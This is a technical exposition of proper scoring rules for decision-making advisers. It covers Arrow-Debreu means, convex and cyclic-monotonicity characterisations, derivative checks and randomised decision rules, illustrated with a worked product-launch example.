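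The principal sees the evidence before she acts, so no recommendation can change its probability. She can therefore pay for the evidence forecast with any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, without distorting the advice. She can also give the adviser a fixed positive share of the utility for each piece of evidence, and he will want the best action in every case even if the shares differ. The conditional means are harder to score, because his recommendations affect them and she can check each one only if its evidence occurs.

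### Arrow-Debreu means

Let m(e) be the mean utility of the recommended action if e occurs. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the adviser report

μ(e) = Q(e) m(e)

instead of m(e). They call this the Arrow-Debreu mean, after the Arrow-Debreu security, which pays 1 if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. An Arrow-Debreu share pays the principal's utility y if e happens and nothing otherwise, so μ(e) is what one such share is worth to the adviser.

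| Trial result | Chance | Recommendation | Conditional mean | Arrow-Debreu mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | Launch | 10 | 6 |
| Weak | 0.4 | Wait | 5 | 2 |

The Arrow-Debreu means add up to 8, the firm's expected profit if it follows the whole plan, compared with 6 if it launches regardless of the trial. The firm can recover a conditional mean by dividing the Arrow-Debreu mean by the adviser's probability for that evidence, as in 2/0.4 = 5, unless that probability is zero.

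The reason for reporting the product is that it keeps the expected payment linear. For any given report and piece of evidence, a proper score must be a straight-line function of y, by much the same argument as for a single mean. The report therefore gives the adviser some number a(e) of securities and some number b(e) of shares for each e, at a total price c. He expects

Σ [a(e) Q(e) + b(e) μ(e)] − c.

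This expression is linear in the chances and the Arrow-Debreu means. With conditional means instead, b(e) would multiply Q(e) m(e), a product of two quantities that the adviser knows and the principal does not.

Suppose one adviser gives a strong trial a chance of 0.2 and a conditional mean of 8, and another gives it a chance of 0.8 and a conditional mean of 2. Both value a share that pays only if the trial is strong at 1.6. Averaging their chances and conditional means gives 0.5 and 5, which would make the share worth 2.5. Averaging their chances and Arrow-Debreu means gives 0.5 and 1.6, which keeps the share's value at 1.6. Someone who thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be correct should also hold this second pair of averages, which implies a conditional mean of 1.6/0.5 = 3.2.

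The earlier argument that the honest expected score is convex needs this linearity.

### The convex-function form

Write x for the adviser's true list of chances and Arrow-Debreu means, x̂ for the list he reports, and f(x̂) for the list of securities and shares he receives. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 5.1 states that a score is proper exactly when his expected payment has the form

F(x̂) + f(x̂) · (x − x̂),

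where F is convex, f is a subgradient of F, and no number of shares is negative. If the number of shares for e is always positive, the score is also strict for the recommendation in that case, provided the adviser thinks e possible.

Apart from the condition on shares, this is the formula for an ordinary proper score. Frongillo and Kash prove a general version in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. It applies to anyone who reports private information and receives a reward that is affine (linear plus a constant) in the true information. An honest report is always among the best exactly when the reward comes from a convex function and its subgradients, as in this formula. The result also covers a seller who offers several goods to a buyer with unknown valuations. In the adviser's case, the goods are securities and shares, and x lists what one unit of each is worth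 to him. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem follows from Frongillo and Kash's result once they have shown that the expected payment is linear in x and that the shares cannot be negative.

The condition on shares is enough to protect every recommendation because changing the advice for one case, such as a weak trial, changes only the Arrow-Debreu mean for that case. The best plan therefore makes all these means as large as possible at once. Whatever numbers the adviser reports, a worse plan cannot raise the value of his shares. Given the best plan, he does best to report its true numbers because F is convex.

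Chances and Arrow-Debreu means are all expected values. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) report in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that only Bregman functions are strictly consistent scores for a list of expected values. As with a single mean, the decision setting requires the extra function of the outcome to be a straight line in y for each piece of evidence.

The simplest example uses half the sum of squares for F, so that f(x̂) = x̂. The adviser receives as many securities as the chance he reports for each e, and as many shares as the Arrow-Debreu mean. The payment is

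s = Q̂(e) + μ̂(e) y − ½ Σ (Q̂(e′)² + μ̂(e′)²),

where the sum runs over all the possible evidence e′. This is Oesterheld and Conitzer's Example 4, which assumes that the means are positive.

If the adviser reports honestly, the last term is ½(0.36 + 0.16 + 36 + 4) = 20.26. He receives 0.6 + 60 − 20.26 = 40.34 if a strong trial is followed by a profit of 10, and 0.4 + 10 − 20.26 = −9.86 if a weak trial is followed by a profit of 5. His expected payment is 20.26.

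| Plan and reported numbers | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Best plan, honest report | 20.26 |
| Best plan, conditional means of 10 and 5 entered by mistake | 7.76 |
| Best plan, chance of a strong trial reported as 0.7, Arrow-Debreu means still 6 and 2 | 20.25 |
| Best plan, chance reported as 0.7, Arrow-Debreu means recalculated as 7 and 1.5 | 19.625 |
| Launch after either result, honest numbers | 18.26 |
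| Wait after either result, honest numbers | 6.76 |

With the plan fixed, a false report costs the adviser half the sum of the squared errors. An adviser who enters the conditional means, 10 and 5, overstates the Arrow-Debreu means by 4 and 3, and so loses ½(16 + 9) = 12.5. The firm can prevent this mistake by asking for the chances and conditional means and doing the multiplication itself. This only relabels the reports, so the incentives stay the same.

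As with one mean, the firm will want to scale the stakes down. If it divides the shares part of the payment by 100, the adviser's stake is 6% after a strong trial and 2% after a weak one, for a total price of 0.20. The firm can scale the evidence part separately, because F remains convex. In the table, reporting a chance of 0.7 instead of 0.6 costs the adviser only 0.01 when the Arrow-Debreu means are right, so a firm that needs the chances to plan its trial should give the evidence part more weight.

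### Choosing the stakes first

With a single mean, the firm could choose any share quantity that never falls as the report rises, and then work out the price. With several numbers it needs a stronger condition, called cyclic monotonicity. For every sequence of reports x₀, x₁, …, xₖ that returns to its starting point, so that xₖ = x₀, the stakes must satisfy

Σ f(xᵢ₋₁) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) ≤ 0, with i running from 1 to k.

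To see why, imagine several advisers with different beliefs sitting in a circle, each submitting his neighbour's honest report instead of his own. The firm still sells the same stakes at the same prices, but to different people. If the total value the advisers place on their stakes rises, at least one of them gains by lying, whatever the prices are. Cyclic monotonicity means that this total cannot rise for any such circle.

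Suppose that strong and weak trials are equally likely, and that the firm sets the stake after a strong trial at μ(strong) percent and the stake after a weak trial at 2μ(strong) + μ(weak) percent. Three advisers, A, B and C, agree on the chances and differ about the means:

| Adviser | Arrow-Debreu means (strong, weak) | Stakes from an honest report | Value of these stakes to him | Stakes he takes by lying | Their value to him |
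|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 1%, 7% | 0.36 | C's | 0.65 |
| B | 5, 1 | 5%, 11% | 0.36 | A's | 0.12 |
| C | 5, 2 | 5%, 12% | 0.49 | B's | 0.47 |
| Total | | | 1.21 | | 1.24 |

No price can make advisers report honestly under this schedule, but comparing them two at a time would not reveal the problem. If two advisers' Arrow-Debreu means differ by d₁ for a strong trial and d₂ for a weak one, exchanging their stakes lowers the total value by (d₁ + d₂)²/100, which is never negative. Checking pairs is enough when the report is a single number. It is also enough if the firm offers only a finite number of different stakes and the possible beliefs form a convex set. This follows from a result by Saks and Yu (2005), for which Frongillo and Kash give a new proof.

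Rockafellar's textbook on convex analysis proves that a function is cyclically monotone exactly when it is a subgradient of some convex function F, and Rochet recognised in 1987 that this matters for incentives. One direction follows from adding up the subgradient inequality around a loop, since the changes in F cancel. For the other, we fix the value of F at one report. Every chain of reports from there to x then gives a lower bound on F(x), and we can set F(x) to the highest of these bounds. Cyclic monotonicity rules out loops with a positive sum, which a chain could otherwise repeat to raise the bound without limit.

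This leads to Theorem 5.2, which replaces F in the convex-function form by a sum of its slopes:

F(x̂) = C + ∫ f(z) · dz, from a starting report b to x̂.

A score is proper exactly when it has this form for some cyclically monotone f with no negative shares. The shares contribute the same amount along any path from b to x̂. In Example 4, they contribute 6²/2 + 2²/2 = 20 whether one raises the mean for a strong trial first or the mean for a weak one. With the faulty schedule, going from means of 0 and 0 to C's means of 5 and 2 adds 0.345 if one raises the mean for a strong trial first but 0.145 if one raises the mean for a weak one first, so no single F could have these slopes.

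### Posting prices

The firm can also let the adviser choose his stakes from a price list. Two reports that buy the same bundle of securities and shares must cost the same, since nobody would submit the dearer one. The price therefore depends only on the bundle q, and one can write it as P(q). An adviser with belief x wants the bundle that maximises q · x − P(q). A bundle q₀ is among his best choices exactly when, for every other bundle q on offer,

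P(q) ≥ P(q₀) + x · (q − q₀).

This is again a subgradient inequality, with belief and bundle exchanged. The adviser's belief is now a slope of the price function at his bundle, whereas in the convex-function form the bundle is a slope of F at his belief. By Theorem 5.4, a score is proper exactly when its bundles and prices satisfy this inequality and no bundle contains a negative number of shares. The value of F at a given belief is then the most an adviser with that belief can earn from the list. Frongillo and Kash make the same exchange in their general setting, where it turns a truthful mechanism into a menu with posted prices.

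Theorem 5.5 builds up the total price from the prices of small purchases. It has the same relation to Theorem 5.4 as Theorem 5.2 has to Theorem 5.1. The adviser starts with some bundle and buys a little at a time, as in the share sale for one mean, until the price of each asset reaches what it is worth to him. If f⁻¹(q) is the list of current prices when he holds q, he pays

∫ f⁻¹(q) · dq, plus or minus a fixed fee.

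In Example 4, he buys shares for a strong trial until their price reaches 6, which costs 18, and shares for a weak trial until their price reaches 2, which costs 2. He also buys securities until their prices reach 0.6 and 0.4, which costs 0.18 and 0.08. The bundle costs 20.26 and is worth 40.52 to him, so he expects to gain 20.26, as before. Cyclic monotonicity makes the cost independent of the order in which he buys. If the cost depended on the order, he could profit by buying and selling assets until he held what he started with.

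The printed theorem gives cyclic monotonicity as the condition for "(strictly) proper" scores, but that condition alone does not make a score strict. Paying the adviser a fixed tenth of the profit meets it, with a sum of zero for every loop, but is not strict for the forecasts. For the score to be strict for every number in the report, the sum must be negative for every loop whose reports are not all the same.

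### Scoring each case separately

A firm may prefer a simpler contract. It asks for the conditional means themselves, waits to see which evidence occurs, and applies a one-mean rule to the forecast for that case alone. It pays for the evidence forecast with a separate Brier score. If the one-mean rule is m̂y − m̂²/2, an honest adviser expects

0.6 × 10²/2 + 0.4 × 5²/2 = 35

from the two means. The same evidence score as in Example 4 adds 0.26.

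The probability of a case affects how much the adviser expects to earn from it, but not his best report for it. Gneiting proves a related result for ordinary forecasts. Multiplying the squared error by a weight w that depends on what happens makes the best forecast the average of wy divided by the average of w. If w is 1 when e occurs and 0 otherwise, this ratio is μ(e)/Q(e), the conditional mean.

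This contract does not look like the convex-function form, but it fits. Suppose the one-mean rule sells q(m̂) shares for a price of c(m̂). The adviser's expected payment from case e is

Q(e) [q(m̂) m(e) − c(m̂)] = q(m̂) μ(e) − c(m̂) Q(e).

The right-hand side is linear in the Arrow-Debreu mean and the chance of e. It describes an adviser who owns q(m̂) shares and owes c(m̂) securities, because he pays for the shares only if e occurs. The theorem allows the number of securities to be negative, but not the number of shares. For each case, the honest expected score is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. In the example it is μ(e)²/(2Q(e)), which gives 36/1.2 = 30 for a strong trial and 4/0.8 = 5 for a weak one.

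The separate contract gives the adviser a stronger incentive to be accurate about unlikely cases. Suppose he reports the chances correctly but overstates the conditional mean for some e by 1. He loses Q(e)/2 under the separate contract and Q(e)²/2 under Example 4, because his error in the Arrow-Debreu mean is Q(e). If e has a chance of 0.1, the losses are 0.05 and 0.005. A firm that needs a usable plan for a rare result therefore has good reason to score the cases separately.

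The general theorem also allows contracts in which the stake in one case depends on the forecast for another. For example, the firm could ask only for the overall mean r and pay ry − r²/2 whatever the trial shows. The adviser would report 8, expect 32, and still want the right action in each case. But if the firm also asked how the 8 divides between the two trials, he would lose nothing by giving the wrong split. Whether the parts of a score can be linked in this way depends on what the firm asks for. Fissler and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, every strictly consistent score for several quantiles, such as a median and a 90th percentile, is a sum of separate scores, one for each quantile.

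### What the adviser can still misstate

Under both Example 4 and the separate contract, the adviser loses by misstating the chance of any evidence. In every case he considers possible, he also loses by recommending a worse action or misstating the mean of the action he recommends. Even with the trial, he still has no such reason to state accurate means for the actions he advises against. The firm may see how Launch turns out after a strong trial and how Wait turns out after a weak one, but it never sees both actions after the same result. To get honest means for every action, it would have to randomise its choice of action.

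The adviser also loses nothing by misstating the spread of outcomes if he keeps the means right. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit carries over to the model with evidence, with the same exceptions. Their result concerns his expected total, and his pay in a particular case can still depend on the spread he reports. In one of their examples, he receives one share for every piece of evidence and an extra share for the evidence with the highest Arrow-Debreu mean. If a strong and a weak trial both have an Arrow-Debreu mean of 4, the firm can use the reported spreads to choose which of them gets the extra share. He expects 12 in total either way, so he has no reason to lie about the spreads or to report them correctly.

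Advice for evidence that the adviser considers impossible also has no consequences for him, because its Arrow-Debreu mean is zero whatever he recommends. If the evidence turns up anyway, the firm is left with a recommendation that he had no reason to think about.

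## Checking a differentiable score by its derivatives

To check a payment formula against the theorems of the last section, the principal would have to find the convex function behind it or examine every possible loop of reports. If the payments change smoothly with the report, she can use derivatives instead. Othman and Sandholm gave such a test for two outcomes, and Oesterheld and Conitzer extend it to any number of outcomes and pieces of evidence.

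### One mean

Suppose the firm pays q(r)y − c(r) for a reported mean r and a profit y. An adviser who believes the mean is m then expects

V(r) = m q(r) − c(r).

If honesty is best, the slope of V must be zero at r = m, whatever m is. This gives the price equation

c′(r) = r q′(r).

It is the rule of the share sale in the form of derivatives: the next small slice costs r per whole share. If we substitute it back into the slope of V, we get

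V′(r) = (m − r) q′(r).

If q rises with the report, then, as with two outcomes, no false report can beat the truth.

The price equation does not guarantee this by itself. For example, q(r) = (10 − r)/100 and c(r) = −r²/200 satisfy it and keep the adviser's stake nonnegative for reports up to 10. If he expects 6, he earns 0.42 by reporting 6, 0.50 by reporting 10 and 0.60 by reporting 0. The truth is his worst report because the stake shrinks as the report rises.

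A score for one mean must therefore have a stake that is never negative and never falls as the report rises, and a price that satisfies c′ = r q′.

A payment formula may not give the stake and the price separately. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Lemma E.1 shows that one can always divide a differentiable proper score into differentiable parts by comparing what it pays at two different utilities. Suppose a report of 6 pays −0.18, 0.12 or 0.42 when the profit is 0, 5 or 10. The payment rises by 0.60 over 10 units of profit, so the stake is 6%, and the payment at zero profit shows that the price is 0.18. The middle payment lies halfway between the others, as it should. If the firm forgave losses, the three payments would be 0, 0.12 and 0.42, which do not lie on a line, so the score would fail even without a check of its derivatives.

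The firm that charges the reported price for every share also violates the price equation. Its stake is r/100 and its price is r²/100, so the price has slope r/50, twice what the equation allows.

### Recovering the two-outcome test

Now let success have utility 1 and failure utility 0, so that the mean is the chance of success p. In the earlier notation, f is the payment for success and g the payment for failure:

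f(p) = q(p) − c(p) and g(p) = −c(p).

The stake is therefore q = f − g, and the price is c = −g. Putting these into c′ = p q′ gives, line by line,

−g′(p) = p [f′(p) − g′(p)]

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

f′(p)/g′(p) = (p − 1)/p.

The last line is Othman and Sandholm's ratio condition. Their requirement that success pay more than failure says that the stake is positive. The sign condition they left out says that the stake rises, because the second line implies

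q′(p) = f′(p) − g′(p) = f′(p)/(1 − p),

which is positive exactly when f′ is. It is easy to lose a minus sign here, since the failure payment is −c and not c. Oesterheld and Conitzer's own printed version of the ratio omits it, although the price equation they reach is correct.

### Several means

Suppose the firm runs its sales trial before acting, and everyone knows that strong and weak results are equally likely. The adviser reports two Arrow-Debreu means, m₁ for a strong trial and m₂ for a weak one. Profits lie between 0 and 10, so each mean lies between 0 and 5. For a total price c, he receives a stake q₁ that pays after a strong trial and a stake q₂ that pays after a weak one.

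Both stakes may depend on both reported means. When the adviser raises m₁ slightly, the price has to change by the value of everything that he thereby gains or gives up:

∂c/∂m₁ = m₁ ∂q₁/∂m₁ + m₂ ∂q₂/∂m₁.

The symbol ∂ denotes the slope in one variable with the others held fixed. The equation for m₂ has the same form. Oesterheld and Conitzer state in Proposition E.2 that a differentiable score is proper exactly when such an equation holds for every number in the report, the quantities are cyclically monotone, and no number of shares is negative.

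The first half of the proof shows that a proper score satisfies the equations, by the same argument as for a single mean. An honest report maximises the adviser's expected pay, so the slope of expected pay in each coordinate must be zero at that report. The second half shows that a score satisfying the equations is proper. Once the firm has chosen the quantities, the equations fix every slope of the price, and so fix the price up to a constant fee. The general theorem guarantees that at least one proper score has these quantities, and by the first half that score satisfies the equations. Any other score that has the same quantities and satisfies the equations differs from it only by a constant fee, which doesn't affect incentives, so that score is proper too.

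Cyclic monotonicity is the awkward part, because it concerns loops of every length. For differentiable quantities it becomes a condition on the matrix of their derivatives:

| | Raise m₁ | Raise m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in q₁ | ∂q₁/∂m₁ | ∂q₁/∂m₂ |
| Change in q₂ | ∂q₂/∂m₁ | ∂q₂/∂m₂ |

The matrix must be symmetric, so the strong-trial stake must change with the mean for a weak trial at the same rate as the weak-trial stake changes with the mean for a strong trial. It must also be positive semidefinite. If the reported means change by small amounts d₁ and d₂, multiplying each amount by the resulting change in the corresponding stake and adding the two products must never give a negative total. A symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite when neither diagonal entry is negative and their product is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry.

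*Gradient Networks for Magnetic Modeling of Synchronous Machines* (2026) uses the same two conditions for a model of electric machines. Symmetry ensures that the model's output is the slope of some function, and positive semidefiniteness makes the output monotone. With one mean, the matrix is the single number q′, which is always symmetric, so the two-outcome test has no symmetry condition.

### A monotone schedule that no price fits

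Let the stakes, in percent, be

q₁ = m₁ + m₂ and q₂ = m₂.

Each stake rises with its own mean, and neither stake is ever negative. The schedule also passes every comparison between two advisers. If their means differ by d₁ and d₂, exchanging their stakes lowers the total value by (d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²)/100, which is never negative.

The price equations, with the price also in hundredths, require

∂c/∂m₁ = m₁ and ∂c/∂m₂ = m₁ + m₂.

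Differentiating the first equation with respect to m₂ gives 0, and differentiating the second with respect to m₁ gives 1. If a price function satisfied both equations, both results would equal its mixed second derivative, which cannot depend on the order of differentiation. So no price function satisfies both equations.

The firm can still try to add up the slopes, but the result depends on the path. For means of 3 and 1, raising m₂ first gives a price of 0.05, while raising m₁ first gives 0.08. Under either formula, an adviser with these means does better by lying:

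| Price formula, in hundredths | Expected pay if honest | Best report | Expected pay from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (m₁² + m₂²)/2 | 0.08 | 3 and 4 | 0.125 |
| (m₁ + m₂)²/2 | 0.05 | 0 and 4 | 0.08 |

A search for bad loops might take a long time to find this fault. *Relaxation systems and cyclic monotonicity* (2023) gives a test for linear schedules like this one. The test uses an angle, computed from the schedule's matrix, that measures how far the matrix is from being symmetric. All loops of n beliefs pass exactly when the angle is at most 180/n degrees. Here the angle is 30 degrees, so every loop of up to six beliefs passes and some loop of seven fails. If q₁ were m₁ + 0.1m₂, the angle would be about 2.9 degrees, and the shortest failing loop would have 63 beliefs.

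An example from *Lectures on maximal monotone operators* is at the other extreme. In the firm's terms, its stakes are m₂ and −m₁. Adding 5 to the second stake keeps it from going negative and changes nothing else. Exchanging stakes between two advisers never changes their total value, but three advisers with means of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are enough to show that no price works. In all three examples, the matrix of derivatives also shows this, because its two off-diagonal entries differ.

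The firm can repair its schedule by averaging those two entries:

q₁ = m₁ + m₂/2 and q₂ = m₁/2 + m₂, with price (m₁² + m₁m₂ + m₂²)/2.

An adviser now loses 0.015 if he overstates both means by 1, but only 0.005 if he overstates one by 1 and understates the other by 1. With separate stakes of m₁ and m₂ percent, he would lose 0.01 in either case. The link therefore suits a firm that cares more about the overall mean than about how it divides between the two trials.

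Symmetry ensures that a price exists, but not that honesty is best. Take

q₁ = m₁ + 2m₂ and q₂ = 2m₁ + m₂, with price (m₁² + 4m₁m₂ + m₂²)/2.

The matrix is symmetric and both price equations hold, but the product of the diagonal entries is 1, which is less than the square of the other entry, 4. An adviser with means of 3 and 1 expects 0.11 from reporting honestly and 0.225 from reporting 0 and 5. The missing sign condition is again the cause, and checking that each stake rises with its own mean doesn't detect the problem.

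If the firm already has a price that satisfies the equations at every report, it does not need to check symmetry separately. The equations make q₁ and q₂ the slopes of the honest expected score, F = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ − c, so the matrix contains the second derivatives of F and must be symmetric. A firm that has chosen only the stakes should check symmetry before looking for a price.

The firm can also avoid the problem by choosing a convex F and using its slopes as the stakes. *Gradient Networks* (2024) describes neural networks whose outputs are guaranteed to be the slopes of a convex function, and proves that they can approximate the slopes of any differentiable convex function. The firm would still have to make sure no stake was negative.

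### Probabilities that must add up to one

The proposition also has an equation for each reported chance Q(e). If the adviser raises the reported chance of a strong trial and changes nothing else, his chances no longer add up to 1, and the score may not be defined. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that defining the derivative therefore requires saying which other chances fall to compensate. They leave the choice open because it does not affect the proposition or its proof.

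Ignoring the constraint can make a good score look bad. Suppose the firm pays the logarithmic score, log Q̂(e), for the evidence forecast. In the language of securities, the adviser receives log Q̂(e) securities for each e at a price of zero. If one raises the chance of a strong trial alone, the securities gain value at the rate

Q(strong) × 1/Q(strong) = 1,

while the price does not change, so the equation appears to fail. All this shows is that an adviser would inflate his chances if they did not have to add up to 1. When the chance of a weak trial falls by the same amount, the securities for a weak trial lose value at a rate of 1, the two effects cancel, and the equation holds.

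It is simpler to remove the constraint first. With two possible results, the adviser reports only the chance p of a strong trial. Giving him the same number of securities for both results amounts to a sure payment, so only the difference between the two numbers matters. For the logarithmic score, the quantity and price become

q(p) = log p − log(1 − p) and c(p) = −log(1 − p).

The slopes of q and c are 1/(p(1 − p)) and 1/(1 − p), so c′ = p q′, as for one mean. With n pieces of evidence, n − 1 chances are free to vary. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) takes a similar approach to ordinary forecasts with many outcomes, working in a flat set of n − 1 dimensions where derivatives have their usual meaning.

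The matrix test also requires Arrow-Debreu means. The separate contract of the last section pays m̂y − m̂²/2 in each case, where m̂ is the conditional mean. If a case has chance Q and Arrow-Debreu mean μ, the contract gives the adviser μ/Q shares and −μ²/(2Q²) securities. The slope of the shares in Q and the slope of the securities in μ are both −μ/Q², as symmetry requires. With Q and the conditional mean m as coordinates, the corresponding slopes would be 0 and −m, and the test would wrongly reject a proper contract.

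### Scores with steps

A firm may prefer a short menu to a continuous schedule. Suppose it gives the adviser 5% of the profit if he reports a mean below 5, and 10% if he reports 5 or more. The stake is constant on each side of 5, so q′ is zero there, and the price equation requires the price to be constant on each side too. The equation doesn't determine how much the price should rise at 5.

By the same reasoning as in the share sale, the extra 5% must cost exactly what it is worth to an adviser who expects 5, which is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

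If the firm charges 0.10, the score passes the derivative test everywhere except at the step, where the derivative does not exist. But an adviser who expects 3 values the extra stake at 0.15, so he gains 0.05 by overstating. Every adviser who expects more than 2 reports at least 5. If the firm charges 0.40, every adviser who expects between 5 and 8 understates.

Auction theory has the same equation and the same gap. *Myerson's Payment Characterization* derives that the slope of a bidder's payment equals his value times the slope of the quantity he receives, but only "almost everywhere", a phrase that allows exceptions at isolated points such as steps. *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* writes the payment instead as an integral over changes in quantity. In the firm's notation, this is

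c(r) = ∫ t dq(t), plus a constant.

The integral multiplies each change in the stake by the report t at which it occurs. It can include jumps as well as gradual rises. For example, a jump of 0.05 at t = 5 adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

The subgradient condition works in every case because it does not require the stake to be continuous. At the correct price, and with the first 5% free, the honest expected score is 0.05m for m below 5 and 0.10m − 0.25 for m of 5 or more. The two pieces meet at 0.25, where the curve has a kink but remains convex. If the extra stake costs 0.10, the curve jumps from 0.25 to 0.40. A convex function cannot jump inside its domain, so the score is not proper. At a mean of 3, the line for a report of 5 is then at 0.20, while the honest expected score is 0.15, so the adviser gains 0.05 by reporting 5 instead of 3.

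With several means, a step's location matters as well as its price. Suppose the firm offers either 5% after both trial results or 10% after both. The larger bundle adds 0.05(m₁ + m₂) to the value of the adviser's stakes, so at any given price he takes it when m₁ + m₂ is high enough. The firm cannot reserve it for advisers whose m₁ is at least 3, because at m₁ = 3 the extra shares are worth 0.20 to someone with m₂ = 1 and 0.35 to someone with m₂ = 4, and no single price makes both indifferent between the bundles. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* shows that the boundary between two bundles must be perpendicular to the difference between them. Steps must meet this condition, just as smooth schedules must meet the symmetry condition.

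Oesterheld and Conitzer say that extending their derivative test to scores that are not differentiable seems difficult, because it is unclear what could replace the derivative when the quantities jump. The auction integral can replace it for one mean. For several means, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* offers a partial substitute that uses no derivatives. If the possible beliefs form a convex set, a score is proper whenever each belief has a neighbourhood in which an adviser who holds that belief never gains by reporting a different one, and an adviser who holds a different one never gains by reporting that belief. The proof links the truth to a distant lie by a chain of nearby beliefs along a straight line and combines the inequalities between neighbours. The underpriced step fails this check because an adviser who expects 4.9 gains 0.145 by reporting 5.

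### The checks in order

1. Fix a report and a piece of evidence, and compare the payments at three or more utilities. If they do not lie on a straight line, the score is not proper.
2. The slope of that line is the number of shares. It must never be negative, and it must be positive wherever the firm wants a strict incentive for the recommendation.
3. Rewrite the report in Arrow-Debreu means and free chances, leaving out one chance because the others determine it. Then read off the quantities and the price.
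4. Look for steps. All along each boundary, the price must change by exactly what the change in quantities is worth to an adviser there. The new quantities must also be worth relatively more to advisers on the side that receives them; with one mean, this says that the stake never steps down.
5. Between steps, check the price equation for every number in the report. If the firm has no price yet, check that the matrix of derivatives is symmetric, and then find the price by adding up its slopes.
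6. Check that the matrix is positive semidefinite at every report. If every change in the report gives a positive total, and not just a non-negative one, any false number lowers the adviser's expected pay.
7. Choose a few beliefs and compute the expected pay from honest reports and from some distant lies. If a lie pays more, there is a mistake in one of the earlier steps.

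## Getting a full distribution from one adviser

Suppose a principal always follows the recommendation and wants it to be the best action given the adviser's beliefs, whatever they are. The principal can then pay the adviser in a way that rewards accuracy about the recommended action's mean outcome, but little else. A firm that also needs to know the chance of earning nothing must either take the worse action occasionally, try the chosen action more than once, or accept slightly biased advice.

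### Taking the worse action now and then

Othman and Sandholm left open how to pay an adviser when the principal randomises. Chen and Kash answered the question in 2011, and Chen and colleagues give the simplest payment that works. The adviser forecasts the full distribution of every action. The firm reads the report, chooses a probability D(a) for each action a, and draws the action by lot. It then pays him

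S(P̂ₐ, o) / D(a),

where P̂ₐ is his forecast for the action it took, o is the outcome, and S is any ordinary proper score. If his true belief about action a is Pₐ, he expects

Σ D(a) × S(P̂ₐ, Pₐ) / D(a) = Σ S(P̂ₐ, Pₐ), added up over all the actions.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same payment as if the firm could take every action and score every forecast. He therefore gains nothing by steering the firm towards a particular action.

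Suppose the firm takes the action with the higher reported mean 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. With honest forecasts, it expects a profit of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 5 = 5.95, which is 0.05 less than if it always launched. It divides the score for Launch by 0.95 and the score for Wait by 0.05, so it multiplies any payment for Wait by 20.

Under the Brier score, the adviser expects 0.52 from an honest forecast for Launch and 1 from an honest forecast for Wait, for a total of 1.52. He can still make the firm wait 95% of the time, for example by swapping the chances of 0 and 10 in his forecast for Launch. But this lowers his expected score for that forecast to 0.44 and his total to 1.44.

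Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything, so the student has no reason to neglect any question.

### Why every action needs a chance

Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a payment formula a strictly proper pair if the expected payment for a report does not depend on the principal's probabilities of choosing each action, and only the honest report maximises that payment. They prove that such a pair needs full support, meaning that the decision rule gives every action a positive probability after every report.

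The reason is the same as for deterministic rules with two outcomes. Suppose the firm launched for certain after some report, and its probabilities of launching and waiting were then held fixed. Two advisers who disagreed only about Wait would have the same best report, which could not be honest for both.

Full support is also enough, as the division by D(a) shows. Theorem 4.2 of Chen and colleagues describes all the payments that work:

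G(P̂) − G′(P̂) : P̂ + G′(P̂)ₐₒ / D(a).

Here P̂ is the whole table of forecasts, G is a strictly convex function of that table, and the colon means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding the products. Apart from the division in the last term, the formula is the general form of an ordinary proper score.

The theorem allows more than one way to pay the adviser. Adding a constant to one action's row of G′ doesn't change the incentives, because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. This lets the firm pay the adviser his total honest score of 1.52 up front and divide only the surprise by D(a). The surprise is the difference between the score he gets for the action taken and the score he would expect from it if his forecast were true.

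| What happens after an honest report | Whole score divided by D(a) | Only the surprise divided by D(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch earns 10 | 0.72 | 1.69 |
| Launch earns nothing | 0.29 | 1.27 |
| Wait earns 5 | 20.00 | 1.52 |
| Expected payment | 1.52 | 1.52 |

In the second version, the firm pays nothing extra if it waits and earns 5, the outcome the adviser called certain. He faces a large deduction only if his forecast for Wait proves wrong.

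With a single adviser, the full-support requirement has a narrow exception. His own report determines the probabilities of the actions, so the firm may rule out an action after some reports, provided that G′ is zero for that action at those reports. In an example from Chen and Kash's paper, each action either succeeds or fails, and the firm takes each with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so it never takes an action whose reported chance is zero. The firm pays Σ(2p − p²) for a success and −Σp² for a failure, where the sums run over the reported chances p of all the actions.

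The principal never takes an action that the adviser says has no chance of success, but he still expects a lower payment if he says this falsely. If he believes that Launch has a 0.5 chance of success and Wait a 0.25 chance, he expects 0.3125 from an honest report and 0.25 from reporting zero for Wait. The rule avoids large payments, but in this example the principal waits a third of the time after an honest report, which lowers her chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.42.

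The exception cannot extend to a whole region of reports. If the firm never waited after any report in some region, two advisers there who differed only about Wait would again each expect the same payment from the other's report as from their own. Chen and colleagues prove that any report that rules out an action has another report arbitrarily close to it that gives every action some chance of being chosen. They also doubt that the exception is useful in practice.

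### Ordinary scores work again

The scores that failed earlier become usable once the firm randomises its choice. Without randomisation, an adviser paid by the logarithmic score who saw a 0.5 chance for Launch and 0.25 for Wait could raise his expected score by about 0.13 by reporting 0.2 for Launch. With randomisation, the same lie lowers his expected score by about 0.22, whatever positive probabilities the firm uses.

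Squared error works too. An honest adviser expects to lose 24 on Launch and nothing on Wait, and no report can reduce the 24. If he overstates either mean by 1, he expects to lose 1 more, so the firm gets accurate means for both actions.

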